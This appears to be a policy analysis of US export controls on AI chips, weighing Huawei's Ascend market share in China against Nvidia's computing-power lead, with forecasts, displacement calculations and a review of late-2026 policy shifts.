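DeepSeek's tools also make it easier to return to Nvidia, which critics of the controls tend to overlook. If the same program runs on both kinds of chip, a company can switch in either direction at little cost. Huawei's new users are therefore less tied to it than Nvidia's were when almost everyone wrote for CUDA. This weakens the fear that a few years without Nvidia will lock China into Huawei's software, and equally the hope that a few years of Nvidia sales would lock China back into CUDA.

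### Huawei's prospects abroad

If Huawei stayed in China, the United States would lose that market but keep its lead everywhere else. The last step of the argument, that Huawei will expand abroad, therefore has the most serious consequences for American companies, but there is currently little evidence for it.

Huawei certainly wants to sell abroad. On 17 September, the day Xu made his claim, The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reported that the company was exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt. According to an earlier ServerNews headline, Huawei had begun selling its AI data-centre systems worldwide. Huang told the Financial Times that Huawei had "conquered every market they've engaged in", and its record in telecoms equipment gives that claim some support.

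Xu was much more modest. He had ruled out a general expansion abroad until Huawei could meet Chinese demand. He said the company already supplied a limited number of foreign customers, but conceded that it would probably be some time before anyone outside China saw it as a threat to Nvidia.

The production figures support his view. If Huawei exported a tenth of the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026, those 150,000 chips would provide as much computing power as about 88,000 Nvidia H100s, or 0.4% of the computing power Nvidia produces that year. Chinese companies, which already can't get enough chips, would have to go without them.

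Huawei also lacks the captive market abroad that it has in China. A data centre in Malaysia that can get American chips has little reason to buy an Ascend 950DT when Nvidia's much faster B300 costs about the same. Huawei's likeliest foreign customers are buyers that Washington bars from getting American chips and governments that don't want to depend on American permission.

Those customers might still matter politically. Keith Krach, a former State Department official, warned on 4 August that Huawei's rapid international expansion was helping Beijing to narrow the gap in AI (Compton, 2026, *China narrows America's AI lead as Huawei expands its global tech footprint*). Krach has long regarded Huawei as a threat, and during Trump's first term he ran a campaign to keep its equipment out of other countries' mobile networks. Beijing could decide that a few showcase data centres abroad are worth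 a slightly worse chip shortage at home. Huawei could supply those data centres now, but it could not supply enough chips to take a noticeable share of Nvidia's foreign sales.

Huawei could have chips to spare by 2030 if China's output of advanced memory grows as fast as it does in Epoch AI's most optimistic forecast. Castellano expects annual shipments of Chinese accelerators to reach nine or ten million by then, more than three times the current rate on IDC's figures. He warns that manufacturing limits and the cost of leaving CUDA could hold them back. If nine million chips each matched this year's Ascend average, they would provide about 5.3 million H100-equivalents, less than a quarter of what Nvidia makes in 2026. Better Chinese chips would raise that total, but Nvidia's chips will improve too.

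### What the controls cost Nvidia

Nvidia said American restrictions cost it $8 billion in revenue in one quarter of 2025. An analyst told Fortune that August that Nvidia's share price did not yet reflect the possibility of losing this revenue permanently.

Nvidia then grew so fast elsewhere that the loss of China was hard to see in its revenue. In May 2026, when Huang said that Nvidia had largely conceded China, the company reported quarterly revenue of $81.6 billion, up 85% from a year earlier, according to OODA Loop's *Nvidia says it has ‘largely conceded’ China’s AI chip market to Huawei*. On 17 November it announced revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October and forecast $130 billion for the next, assuming no sales in China (Wraight 2026, *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn*). Nvidia's data-centre business now takes in as much in about ten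 days as Huawei expects to earn from AI chips in all of 2026.

Nvidia does not seem to need Chinese revenue to pay for research, although critics of the controls often say that American companies do. Its operating expenses, which include all its research, came to $9.2 billion in the October quarter. In the same quarter, it spent $28.1 billion on dividends and share buybacks. It already had the money to spend another $8 billion on research.

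The loss may grow. Morgan Stanley thinks China's AI chip market could be worth $67 billion in 2030, with Chinese companies supplying 86% of it, which would leave about $9 billion for foreign suppliers. With the 95% share that Huang remembers, Nvidia would earn about $64 billion. But that is only about 15% of what its data-centre business earns in a year at its current rate.

Castellano's headline figure of $70 billion is less useful. It comes from a Reuters report of 23 November that Chinese customers had expressed interest in more than six million Nvidia graphics cards, worth nearly $70 billion at list prices. Castellano notes that these were not orders. The average price is under $12,000, less than half the roughly $25,000 an H200 might cost, so many of the cards must have been weaker models. Six million is more than the 4.8 million accelerators that IDC's forecast implies for the whole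 Chinese market in 2026, which suggests that some buyers asked several sellers for the same cards.

Even if the interest was real, Huawei could not have satisfied it, because six million cards is four times Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output for the year. Much of the business that Nvidia lost has not gone to any other supplier, and Chinese companies have had to manage with fewer chips.

The loss of software users is harder to value. Nvidia could replace Chinese revenue with American revenue, but it can't replace Chinese developers in the same way. Chinese companies release many of the world's most popular downloadable models, and if their engineers tuned these for Ascend first, the models might one day run better on Huawei's chips than on Nvidia's. Foreign companies that use the models would then have a reason to consider Ascend. DeepSeek has so far kept its tools working on both companies'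 chips, which is in its interest as long as it trains on Nvidia's. The loss of users is still the strongest part of Huang's case, because the damage could already be serious by the time it appears in financial results.

### What selling H200s would do to China's computing power

Huang and Sacks wanted to slow Huawei by competing with it. Whether this works depends on displacement, the number of Huawei chips that go unsold for each Nvidia chip sold in China. The lower displacement is, the more Nvidia's sales add to China's computing power instead of replacing Huawei's sales.

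An H200 provides about one H100-equivalent, and Epoch AI's average for a 2026 Ascend is 0.59. The effect of selling H200s is therefore:

change in China's computing power = number of H200s × (1 − 0.59 × displacement)

For a million H200s, the results are:

| Ascends unsold for each H200 | Computing power lost from Huawei | Net gain for China |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 H100-equivalents |
| 0.5 | 295,000 | 705,000 |
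| 1 | 590,000 | 410,000 |
| 1.7 | about 1,000,000 | about 0 |

China gains computing power even if every H200 it buys replaces a Huawei Ascend, because the H200 is much faster. The gain disappears only if each H200 displaces about 1.7 Ascends.

On this scale, that could not have happened in 2026. A million H200s would have had to displace 1.7 million Ascends, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only 1.5 million. Even if the H200s had replaced all of Huawei's AI chip sales for the year, China would have gained a million H100-equivalents and lost 880,000.

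The remedy looks better if buyers have fixed budgets and Huawei has plenty of stock. At the autumn price of about 80,000 yuan ($12,000), a company could buy roughly two 950PRs for the price of one $25,000 H200. Two 950PRs provide about one H100-equivalent of computing power, the same as one H200. A company that bought the H200 instead would therefore gain no computing power, and Huawei would lose two sales. The company would still gain in the decode stage of inference, because the H200 has much faster memory than the two 950PRs combined.

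Weaker Nvidia chips would need to displace far fewer Ascends to reduce China's total computing power. An H20 provides only about 0.15 H100-equivalents, so China would lose computing power if every four H20s displaced slightly more than one Ascend. This makes the H20 better than the H200 for hurting Huawei without helping Chinese developers train large models. The drawback is that the H20's fast memory makes it well suited to running models, so China would gain capacity to run them while losing capacity to train them.

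But Huawei was short of chips in 2026. On 28 August, Liang (2026) reported in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that the 910C had sold out and that Chinese chips still could not fully replace the H200. Three weeks later Xu was urging Huawei's suppliers to produce more, and faster. When demand exceeds supply in this way, if one company gets an H200 instead of a Huawei chip, another customer buys the Huawei chip, and Huawei sells as many as before. Displacement is therefore close to zero, and nearly all of the H200's computing power is a gain for China.

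Huawei might still earn less. If competition from the H200 pushed the price of a 950PR from 80,000 yuan back to January's 60,000, Huawei's revenue per chip would fall by a quarter. Higher memory costs caused most of the price rise, so the cut would come largely out of profit. Selling H200s would then weaken Huawei's finances while strengthening Chinese AI developers. Someone who cares most about competition between chip companies might accept that, but it defeats the purpose of controls meant to limit China's computing power.

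### Whether lost sales would slow Huawei later

Supporters of sales can reply that the calculation covers only one year, while competing with Huawei is meant to leave it with less money and fewer users, so that it makes fewer and worse chips in 2028 or 2030. On this view, sales would increase China's computing power at first but reduce it later.

For the reply to work, the later loss has to be large enough. Nvidia would also have to keep selling, because Chinese companies would return to Huawei as soon as it stopped. Suppose it sold a million H200s a year, with no immediate displacement. Huawei's output would then have to fall by a million H100-equivalents a year for China to be no better off:

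| Huawei's yearly output without competition from Nvidia | Reduction needed to cancel the gain |
|---|---|
| 880,000 H100-equivalents (Epoch AI's estimate for 2026) | More than the whole output |
| about 1.4 million (2028, with Chinese memory and continued 950PR production) | about 70% |
| 12 million (2030, low end of the fast-growth forecast) | about 8% |
| 18 million (2030, high end) | about 6% |

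The long-run case therefore depends on how fast Huawei would otherwise grow. A modest setback to Huawei would make up for the chips Nvidia sold if Huawei would otherwise reach 12 million H100-equivalents by 2030, but no plausible setback would be enough if it would otherwise remain small. Huang's warnings about Chinese "giants" are consistent on this point with his proposal to compete in China, since someone who expects Huawei to stay far behind has little to gain from competing with it there.

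However, the figures for 2030 make the remedy look better than it would be. Few companies would choose an H200 by then, because the chip would be years old. To keep its users, Nvidia would have to sell newer chips, each with the computing power of several H100s, and the reduction needed at Huawei would grow to match.

Lost sales probably wouldn't slow Huawei very much either. Its research budget doesn't depend on Ascend, and the state could replace some of the missing orders. Yu Chengdong, who runs Huawei's consumer business, has admitted that China's advanced chip factories can't meet the demand for both phone chips and AI chips. If customers bought fewer Ascends, Huawei could have SMIC make more phone processors instead, and SMIC would still earn the money it needs to expand.

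Losing users would probably hurt more, since Huawei can't buy their experience elsewhere. But many Chinese companies would keep their software working on Ascend even if they preferred Nvidia, in case Washington changed its policy again. Xu appealed to this concern in September, when he said that Chinese chips were less powerful than imported ones but that their supply was guaranteed, and that people in China would not accept a future in which outsiders decided what they could buy. He was promoting his own product, but anyone who had relied on the H20 had reason to agree.

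Beijing can also decide when Nvidia's chips displace Huawei's. It requires buyers of Nvidia's H200s to explain why a Chinese chip would not do, so Nvidia's chips come in mainly where Huawei has nothing suitable to sell. These imports add to China's computing power and take almost no sales from Huawei. Once Huawei has enough good chips, buyers can no longer give that explanation, and Beijing can turn Nvidia away. Washington could try to hold back its offer of Nvidia chips until Huawei had unsold chips of its own, but by then Beijing would have a strong reason to refuse.

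## The argument that the controls worked

Supporters of the controls can accept that Huawei outsells Nvidia in China and still think the policy is working. Washington set out to limit China's computing power, and they argue that it has left Chinese companies so short of chips that the market Huawei leads is small. On this view, Huawei's market share is a poor guide to how much computing power Chinese companies have.

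Huawei can prosper without weakening this argument. If its output doubled in a year while Nvidia's tripled, Huawei would have a better business, but China would have fallen further behind. *Trump's Reversal on AI Chips Is a Historic Blunder*, published by the conservative think tank American Compass when the Trump administration was about to loosen the rules, says the goal of the controls is the largest possible lead over China in total AI computing power. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the controls as half of a strategy, with the other half being to build more computing power in the United States and with its partners. If success is measured by the gap in total computing power, part of any increase comes from America's own building boom and would have happened without the controls.

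### A forecast from December 2025

The fullest statement of the case is Chris McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, published on 15 December 2025. McGuire was responding to President Trump's decision a week earlier to allow sales of the H200, and the paper came out nine months before Eric Xu said that Ascend had passed Nvidia. McGuire has a stake in the policy's reputation because, according to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, he worked on technology at the National Security Council under President Biden, whose administration wrote the 2022 and 2023 rules.

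McGuire compared the two companies' total computing power, as Epoch AI later did. From their published plans, he calculated that the best American chip was about five times as powerful as the best Chinese one and would be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027. He then tried two assumptions about Huawei's output, the higher of which he thought very aggressive:

| Year | Huawei's chips, middle case | Huawei's chips, high case | Huawei's computing power relative to Nvidia's, high case |
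|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | about 5% |
| 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | about 4% |
| 2027 | 2 million | 4 million | about 2% |

Even in the high case, where Huawei makes five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025, its computing power falls from 5% of Nvidia's to 2%. McGuire concluded that Huawei was "evidence that the controls are working", not a reason to loosen them.

A year later, his middle estimate of Huawei's output looks much too low, but his conclusion has held up. Huawei is so far behind Nvidia that even a twofold error about its production makes little difference. IDC counted about 812,000 Huawei chips for 2025, close to the case he considered extreme. For 2026, Epoch AI expects 1.5 million, halfway between his two cases. Those chips would supply 3.8% as much computing power as Nvidia's, also within his range.

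Two of his other judgments now look weaker. He expected no Huawei chip to outperform the H200 until the end of 2027, but Huawei now plans to release the 960DT early that year, with about the same calculating speed as the H200 and twice the memory speed. He also thought Beijing was almost certainly refusing the H20 to negotiate for better chips, but when Washington offered them, Beijing kept most of those out too. This weakens the claim that China is desperate for computing power, although the companies that want the chips don't decide what Beijing lets in.

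### Other supporters

Somala and Bye of Epoch AI hold a similar view. On 24 September 2026, they published a forecast of a four-year lag and attributed much of it to the controls. They were responding to the chip plans Huawei had shown at its conference a week earlier, not to Xu's remark about market share.

Most of the other statements came before the autumn reports and concern the longer trend. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026, David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, said that China had less computing power than the United States and its allies, and of lower quality. He also complained that the Trump administration had started well by blocking the H20 in April 2025 but that its rules on advanced chips had since become less clear. *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*, from Perry World House, a policy centre at the University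 of Pennsylvania, rejects the idea that Huawei is catching up with Nvidia. Its evidence is a report that Huawei will make only 750,000 of its newest chips in a year. Epoch AI's model for 2026 has the same number of 950PRs, but they are only half of Huawei's expected output.

The American AI developer Anthropic has also called for tighter controls and described two possible futures for 2028. In one, democracies have a commanding lead in AI because policymakers acted. In the other, China is close behind because policymakers left gaps in the controls or loosened them. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain if they had fewer chips, just as Nvidia would gain from selling to them.

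Hardly anyone on this side answered the autumn reports directly. On 7 October, Fedasiuk (2026) argued in *AI Exports and the Dream of a “Tech West”* that the United States should export computing power widely, "just not to China", but his subject was American export strategy. Members of Congress spoke up in November for other reasons. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said on 12 November that agreement on limiting chip exports was growing, according to CNA's *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). He spoke after the scandal that led Jensen Huang to resign from Nvidia.

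John Moolenaar responded to the resignation the same day by asking Congress to put export controls into the annual defence bill (Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Statement on Jensen Huang's Resignation from NVIDIA* (2026)). Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, made a similar appeal three days later (EconoTimes' *US lawmaker seeks tighter chip export controls over Nvidia concerns* (2026)). On 16 November Moolenaar welcomed a new rule on remote access to American chips (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). Both politicians were responding to the scandal and the rule, so their statements are poor evidence of how Washington reacted to the news of Huawei's lead.

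### What Chinese companies do to get chips

If China had enough computing power, its companies would not go to such trouble to get more. Huawei's 910C sold out in August 2026, and buyers accepted steep price rises for the 950DT. Feith noted that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek had publicly described the lack of advanced chips as a major constraint. According to McGuire, DeepSeek repeated the point in the technical paper for a model it released in December 2025. Admitting to a shortage does not help these companies reassure customers and investors, although it does give them a convenient excuse for weaker models.

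Smuggling is also evidence that Chinese companies badly want Nvidia's chips, because buyers of smuggled chips pay extra and take a legal risk. The hardware seized in one smuggling case is typically worth more than the Bureau of Industry and Security's annual enforcement budget, according to City Journal, an American magazine that supports tighter controls. But this evidence is awkward for supporters of the controls, because every chip that gets through adds to the computing power that the controls were meant to deny Chinese companies.

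Renting chips abroad has been the more important route recently. Michael Parekh's *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse* (2026), a 29 November newsletter relaying reporting by The Information, reports that Chinese developers turned to rented chips after Washington cracked down on smuggling about a year earlier. One of them, Moonshot AI, got the vast majority of its Nvidia computing power from data centres outside China and used it to train Kimi K3, released in July. The White House said that Moonshot had trained the model on banned American chips in Thailand, according to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, an interview with McGuire published on 31 July. At the time, Chinese companies could generally rent such chips abroad without a licence.

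A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for much of this renting. A week later, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. Parekh writes that the company had already dropped a planned $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia.

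Suppose Moonshot is six months behind the best American models and each of its releases brings the same improvement as before. With releases twice as far apart, it would make six months' progress in a year and end that year twelve months behind. The real effect might be smaller, since a company that waits longer can put more work into each release. But the estimate suggests that Moonshot's own engineers don't expect Huawei's chips to replace the rented ones soon.

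*Recursive Self-Denial*, by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds of the research firm Rhodium Group, gives a rough idea of how much China as a whole depends on these routes. Published on 2 December 2026, it compares the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese companies. If Washington lets Chinese companies rent from large American cloud providers, the American total is seven times the Chinese total in 2027. If it shuts off renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences, the American total is twelve times the Chinese total. Assuming that the American total is the same in both cases, strict enforcement would reduce Chinese companies' computing power by about two fifths.

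### The data centre at Horinger

Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. In a November study for Epoch AI, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of the cooling equipment on and around the buildings to estimate the site's capacity. The type, size and number of cooling units show how much heat a building can get rid of. Because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, this also shows how much power the chips can draw.

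Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Three appeared to be running. One image showed water vapour over a cooling tower, and another showed coloured smears from turning fans. Cottier and Bye then used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips the company could have installed, allowing four months between sale and use. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 36,000 and 141,000.

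Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest AI data centre in the world, with a range of about 3% to 12% across the whole estimate. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow to 104,000 H100-equivalents when its fourth building opens in December and to 141,000 in early 2028, when a fifth should open with Ascend 950DTs. Even then, it would have only an eighth of Colossus 2's current capacity.

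Comparing two sites doesn't show how the two countries compare, because China could spread its chips over many medium-sized data centres. Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger. Horinger also runs on Huawei's chips, so its size is not evidence about the Nvidia chips that other Chinese companies own. The estimate does not independently confirm Epoch AI's figures for Huawei's output, because it uses those figures to identify the chips.

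But spreading the chips out would not help much, because Huawei has made so few. By the end of March 2026, it had sold 907,000 Ascend 910Cs, according to the same sales estimates. Together they would have about 60% of the computing power of Colossus 2, a single American site. Huawei's expected output for 2026 would have less than 80% of that site's computing power.

### How far behind Chinese models are

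The most serious objection is that Chinese models have stayed close to American ones. A shortage of computing power should eventually hold Chinese models back, and four years have passed since the first controls on AI chips. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) judged that the United States and its partners dominated chips and cloud computing but that China was level with them in AI models. If China can reach parity with so few chips, the controls have achieved little of their purpose.

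Other estimates put China behind, though by less than a year. A joint assessment by the American and British governments found Kimi K3 about six months behind American models in cyber capabilities. In July McGuire put the general gap at six to eight months and conceded that China was "not falling further behind". Seven months earlier, McGuire had predicted that China's shortage would get steadily worse.

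Supporters reply that Chinese developers kept up by using American technology. Besides renting chips, they trained their own models on the answers of American models, a technique called distillation. A developer sends a stronger model hundreds of thousands or millions of questions and teaches its own model to answer similarly, which avoids some of the expensive work of discovering what a good answer looks like. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (17 November 2026) warned that the growing use of distillation could undercut the chip controls. McGuire thinks distillation replaces only part of the training process and that Chinese companies still need a lot of computing power for the rest.

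In internal discussions in October, DeepSeek's researchers put the American lead at about three to six months and thought it could grow to nine if American companies blocked distillation completely, according to Parekh's account of The Information's report. The companies blocking distillation are OpenAI and Anthropic, which tightened their safeguards in September. The extra months would therefore come from those companies' limits on access to model outputs, not from export controls on chips.

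The effects of export controls and of safeguards against distillation are easy to confuse. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives the nine-month figure next to a list of pressures that starts with export controls. The two measures also overlap, because a company that can no longer copy other models has to do more of its own training, which takes more chips. Z.AI, another leading Chinese developer, missed its November date for a model called GLM-5.5, partly because of the safeguards against distillation, and the new limits on rented chips could delay it into 2027, according to The Business Times.

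This reply explains how Kimi K3 could be so good, but it changes the supporters' claim. If Moonshot used American chips in Thailand to train a model only six months behind the best, the controls in force at the time did not stop it. Supporters can say that tighter controls would work, or that the controls limited what Chinese companies could do with their own chips. They can't use the same evidence to show that the existing controls kept Chinese models far behind.

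Their second reply is that computing power does more than improve a country's best model. Kimi K3 is free to download but too large for ordinary computers, and McGuire pointed out that companies mostly have to run it on American chips. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argued on 29 October that America's real advantage over China was about nine times as much computing power, not a few months of research. With more computing power, a country can run more AI researchers and experiments at once, and use more AI in its economy and armed forces. If AI takes over more of the research, the lead in chips should turn into a lead in models. That forecast is plausible, but for now the gap in models is narrow.

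It's also hard to know how much of the lag comes from the controls. In April 2026 Kyle Chan, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, told a House committee that Chinese developers lacked computing power because of both the controls and a shortage of capital. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone. McGuire thinks Chinese companies spend less mainly because they can't buy the chips. He is probably right about the largest companies, judging by the nearly $70 billion of interest in Nvidia's cards that Reuters reported in November. Chan's explanation fits start-ups better, since many couldn't afford tens of thousands of Nvidia chips even if Washington allowed the sale.

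### Ascend chips in daily use

Critics can also point out that Huawei's chips already do useful work. DeepSeek serves live traffic on them, and Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips run popular models and are starting to train new ones. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, from August 2026, leaves open whether this claim is technically plausible.

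Supporters of the controls can accept all of this, because their argument is about quantity. If Meituan's 50,000 accelerators were each as fast as a 910C, together they would equal about 38,000 H100s, or roughly 3% of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicted that developers would train on Chinese chips, at extra cost, when they couldn't get Western ones. On this view, more training on Ascend could reflect a shortage of Western chips as well as Huawei's progress.

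Still, counting chips understates how much Ascend weakens the controls. When DeepSeek moves its users' requests to Huawei's chips, it can keep its Nvidia chips for training, where they are hardest to replace. China therefore gets more out of its few good chips. This won't close a gap as wide as the one Epoch AI describes, but it may help explain why Chinese models have kept up better than one would expect from China's computing power.

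### What happens after 2028

Even if the controls hold China back now, they may push it to build an industry that no longer needs American chips. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* makes this objection, arguing that the controls persuaded Chinese officials and companies that they had to become self-sufficient. Ren Zhengfei has said he leads a network of over 2,000 companies that aims to make China more than 70% self-sufficient in chips by 2028. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* says to take his prediction seriously.

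Supporters of American restrictions have declared victory over Huawei too early before. After the first Trump administration's sanctions, commentators called the company "crippled" and "decimated", according to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of export controls since the Cold War. A few years later, it was competing with Nvidia for the lead in China. That recovery is a good reason not to assume that a shortage will last, although Huawei recovered without getting around the limits on lithography that now hold back its chips.

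Rhodium Group's forecasts make it possible to test the objection. They give the computing power installed in the United States as a multiple of what Chinese companies can use:

| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies rent from American cloud providers | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement, with no H200 sales | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

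Whether Chinese production grows quickly or slowly, the American lead is larger with strict enforcement. Critics would answer that Washington's policy affects how fast production grows, because strict controls drive China to build its own chips and looser ones reduce the pressure. If they are completely right, the choice is between strict controls with fast growth and looser controls with slow growth. The American lead in 2030 is fivefold in both cases, but strict controls would still give the United States a much larger lead in 2027.

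The critics' case therefore depends on what happens after 2030, when China would have a stronger chip industry under strict controls and could narrow the gap further. Some supporters, including Anthropic, give the 2030s less weight because they think that AI systems may soon be able to build their own successors and that a lead in the next few years could be decisive.

### What would prove each side wrong

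Almost no market share figure could count against the argument that the controls worked, because a Huawei share of 28%, 50% or 90% would be compatible with a severe chip shortage. This isn't a flaw in itself, since the argument was never about market share, but its supporters need to say what other evidence would change their minds.

Several outcomes should count against the argument that the controls worked. Huawei might have unsold chips or cut its prices while the controls were still in place, which would suggest that the shortage was over. A Chinese company might match the best American models using only Chinese chips, without renting other chips or distilling other models. Or Huawei's output might grow faster than Nvidia's. McGuire's forecast is specific enough to test. Even in his high case, Huawei supplies only about 2% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2027. If the figure rises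 to 6% or 8%, he was wrong about the most important part of his argument.

Supporters make their claim untestable when they credit the controls with every Chinese setback and blame gaps in the controls for every Chinese success. They may be most tempted to do this with Moonshot's Kimi K3. To make the claim testable, they would have to say in advance how far behind they expect Chinese models to fall now that Washington has restricted chip rentals. They could reasonably start from Moonshot's expectation of a year between releases.

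Critics of the controls have the same problem. *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by 2 December Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was again arguing that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market. A rising share for Huawei fits this view. But Nvidia's sales in China stayed small after Washington allowed the H200, which should count against the idea that American rules kept Nvidia out. Critics can reply that the earlier controls had already turned Beijing against American chips. If they always give that answer, no failed attempt to reopen the market could show that they were wrong.

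A fairer test of the critics' argument is whether the protected market produces the competitor they fear. If they are right, the total computing power of the chips Huawei makes should rise as a share of Nvidia's, and its Ascend chips should start to win large orders in countries where buyers can also choose Nvidia. If Huawei has had most of the Chinese market for several years by 2030, but still produces only a few percent as much computing power as Nvidia and exports very little, then the controls will have made Nvidia lose its Chinese customers without creating a global rival.

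## How the arguments and the rules changed after October 2026

The US government tightened its chip policy sharply in late 2026, apparently for reasons largely unrelated to Huawei's reported lead. Between 15 November and 3 December, the government restricted remote access to American chips, Nvidia stopped shipping the H200 to China, and congressional leaders agreed to add new chip controls to the annual defence bill. The people who made these decisions talked mostly about smuggling and Nvidia's conduct.

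### Who changed position

| Speaker | Up to mid-October 2026 | Since then | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | April: conceding China would harm the United States. September: lobbied against chip controls in the defence bill | 17 November: stopped licensed sales to China. 3 December: accepted that smugglers move its chips | Its conduct and some of its arguments |
| Commerce Department | January: began to consider H200 licences case by case | 15 November: restricted remote access but kept the H200 policy | Its position on remote access |
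| White House | February: argued that selling advanced chips would hold Huawei back | 3 December: Trump called for a "strong, tough, and concise" investigation of Nvidia | Little |
| Republicans in Congress | July: three chip measures were on their way into the defence bill | 3 December: Senator Tim Scott approved their inclusion | Mainly the reasons given |
| Democrats in Congress | September: Senator Elizabeth Warren warned about Nvidia's influence | 3 December: Warren backed all three measures | Nothing |
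| Epoch AI | 24 September: Huawei was about four years behind Nvidia | November: Huawei's Horinger site had 7% of the capacity of the largest American one | New evidence for the same view |
| Rhodium Group | August: the United States led in chips, but China was level in models | 2 December: strict enforcement would widen the American lead in computing power | New forecasts, but no reversal |

None of the later statements answers Eric Xu's claim or IDC's figures. They concern smuggling, remote access or the longer trend.

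Nvidia changed the most. In April Jensen Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country" (quoted in Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Mills (2026) reports in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that at the end of September Nvidia and its rival AMD were still pressing the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions in the defence bill.

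Huang was more deferential when he testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he told senators that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility is to comply. He also admitted that until recently he had not seen Nvidia's place in geopolitics clearly enough. Jim Banks, a Republican senator, complained at the hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill and now said it supported the bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). If Banks was right about Nvidia's new position, the company had reversed itself within about two months.

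Huang kept the principle behind his old argument, that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology, but his written statement did not mention Huawei. The hearing was about smuggled chips, which made it a bad place to ask for permission to sell more of them. EconoTimes had reported a day earlier that he was still warning about a protected market for Huawei, so he had probably not abandoned the argument.

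The Commerce Department tightened its rules on remote access, but neither it nor the White House withdrew the H200 policy that the department had announced in January. The White House's case for selling to China had depended on competition with Huawei, but by December President Trump was talking about the investigation into Nvidia.

Members of Congress had wanted tighter controls well before the autumn, and the scandal at Nvidia gave them a new reason. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records that Scott, the committee's Republican chair, opened the hearing with concerns about smuggling, middlemen in other countries and remote access. He also said that the race with China was "not simply about market share". Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of raising Nvidia's profits by putting national security at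 risk.

Warren had taken this position before. On 23 September she and other Senate Democrats pressed Trump over his dealings with Xi Jinping, China's president, as Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported. This was six days after Xu's claim, but Trump's meeting with Xi was the occasion for it.

Not all conservatives supported putting the chip provisions in the defence bill. On 17 November Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, urged Congress in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) to leave them out, arguing that they would harm the American AI chip industry.

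### Moving the effort to equipment, memory and enforcement

One position lies between the claims that the controls failed and that they worked. Washington offered China the H200, but Beijing kept most of the chips out, so American licences no longer decide how many H200s reach Chinese companies. It may therefore make more sense for Washington to focus its controls on things that China wants and Beijing has no wish to refuse, such as chipmaking equipment, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), smuggled chips and chips for rent abroad.

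Earlier estimates from Epoch AI, Rhodium Group and the press give a rough idea of what is at stake in each case:

| What Washington could restrict | Chinese computing power at stake | When it would matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200s | Up to about 200,000 H100-equivalents, if Beijing keeps to the limit reported in July | Now |
| Remote access, smuggled chips and H200s together | About two fifths of what Chinese companies would otherwise have | 2027 |
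| Smuggled HBM | At least 40,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, and about 10 million in Epoch AI's extreme case for 2028 | 2028 |
| Chipmaking equipment | An unknown part of the 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that Huawei might make with very fast growth | About 2030 |

The rows overlap and come from different models, so they can't be added together. They still suggest the H200 has received more attention in the debate than it deserves. Rented and smuggled chips probably matter more in the next year or two. By 2030, far more depends on how many advanced chips and how much memory China can make.

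Controls on equipment also avoid the main complaint about controls on finished chips, because they don't hand Huawei any customers.

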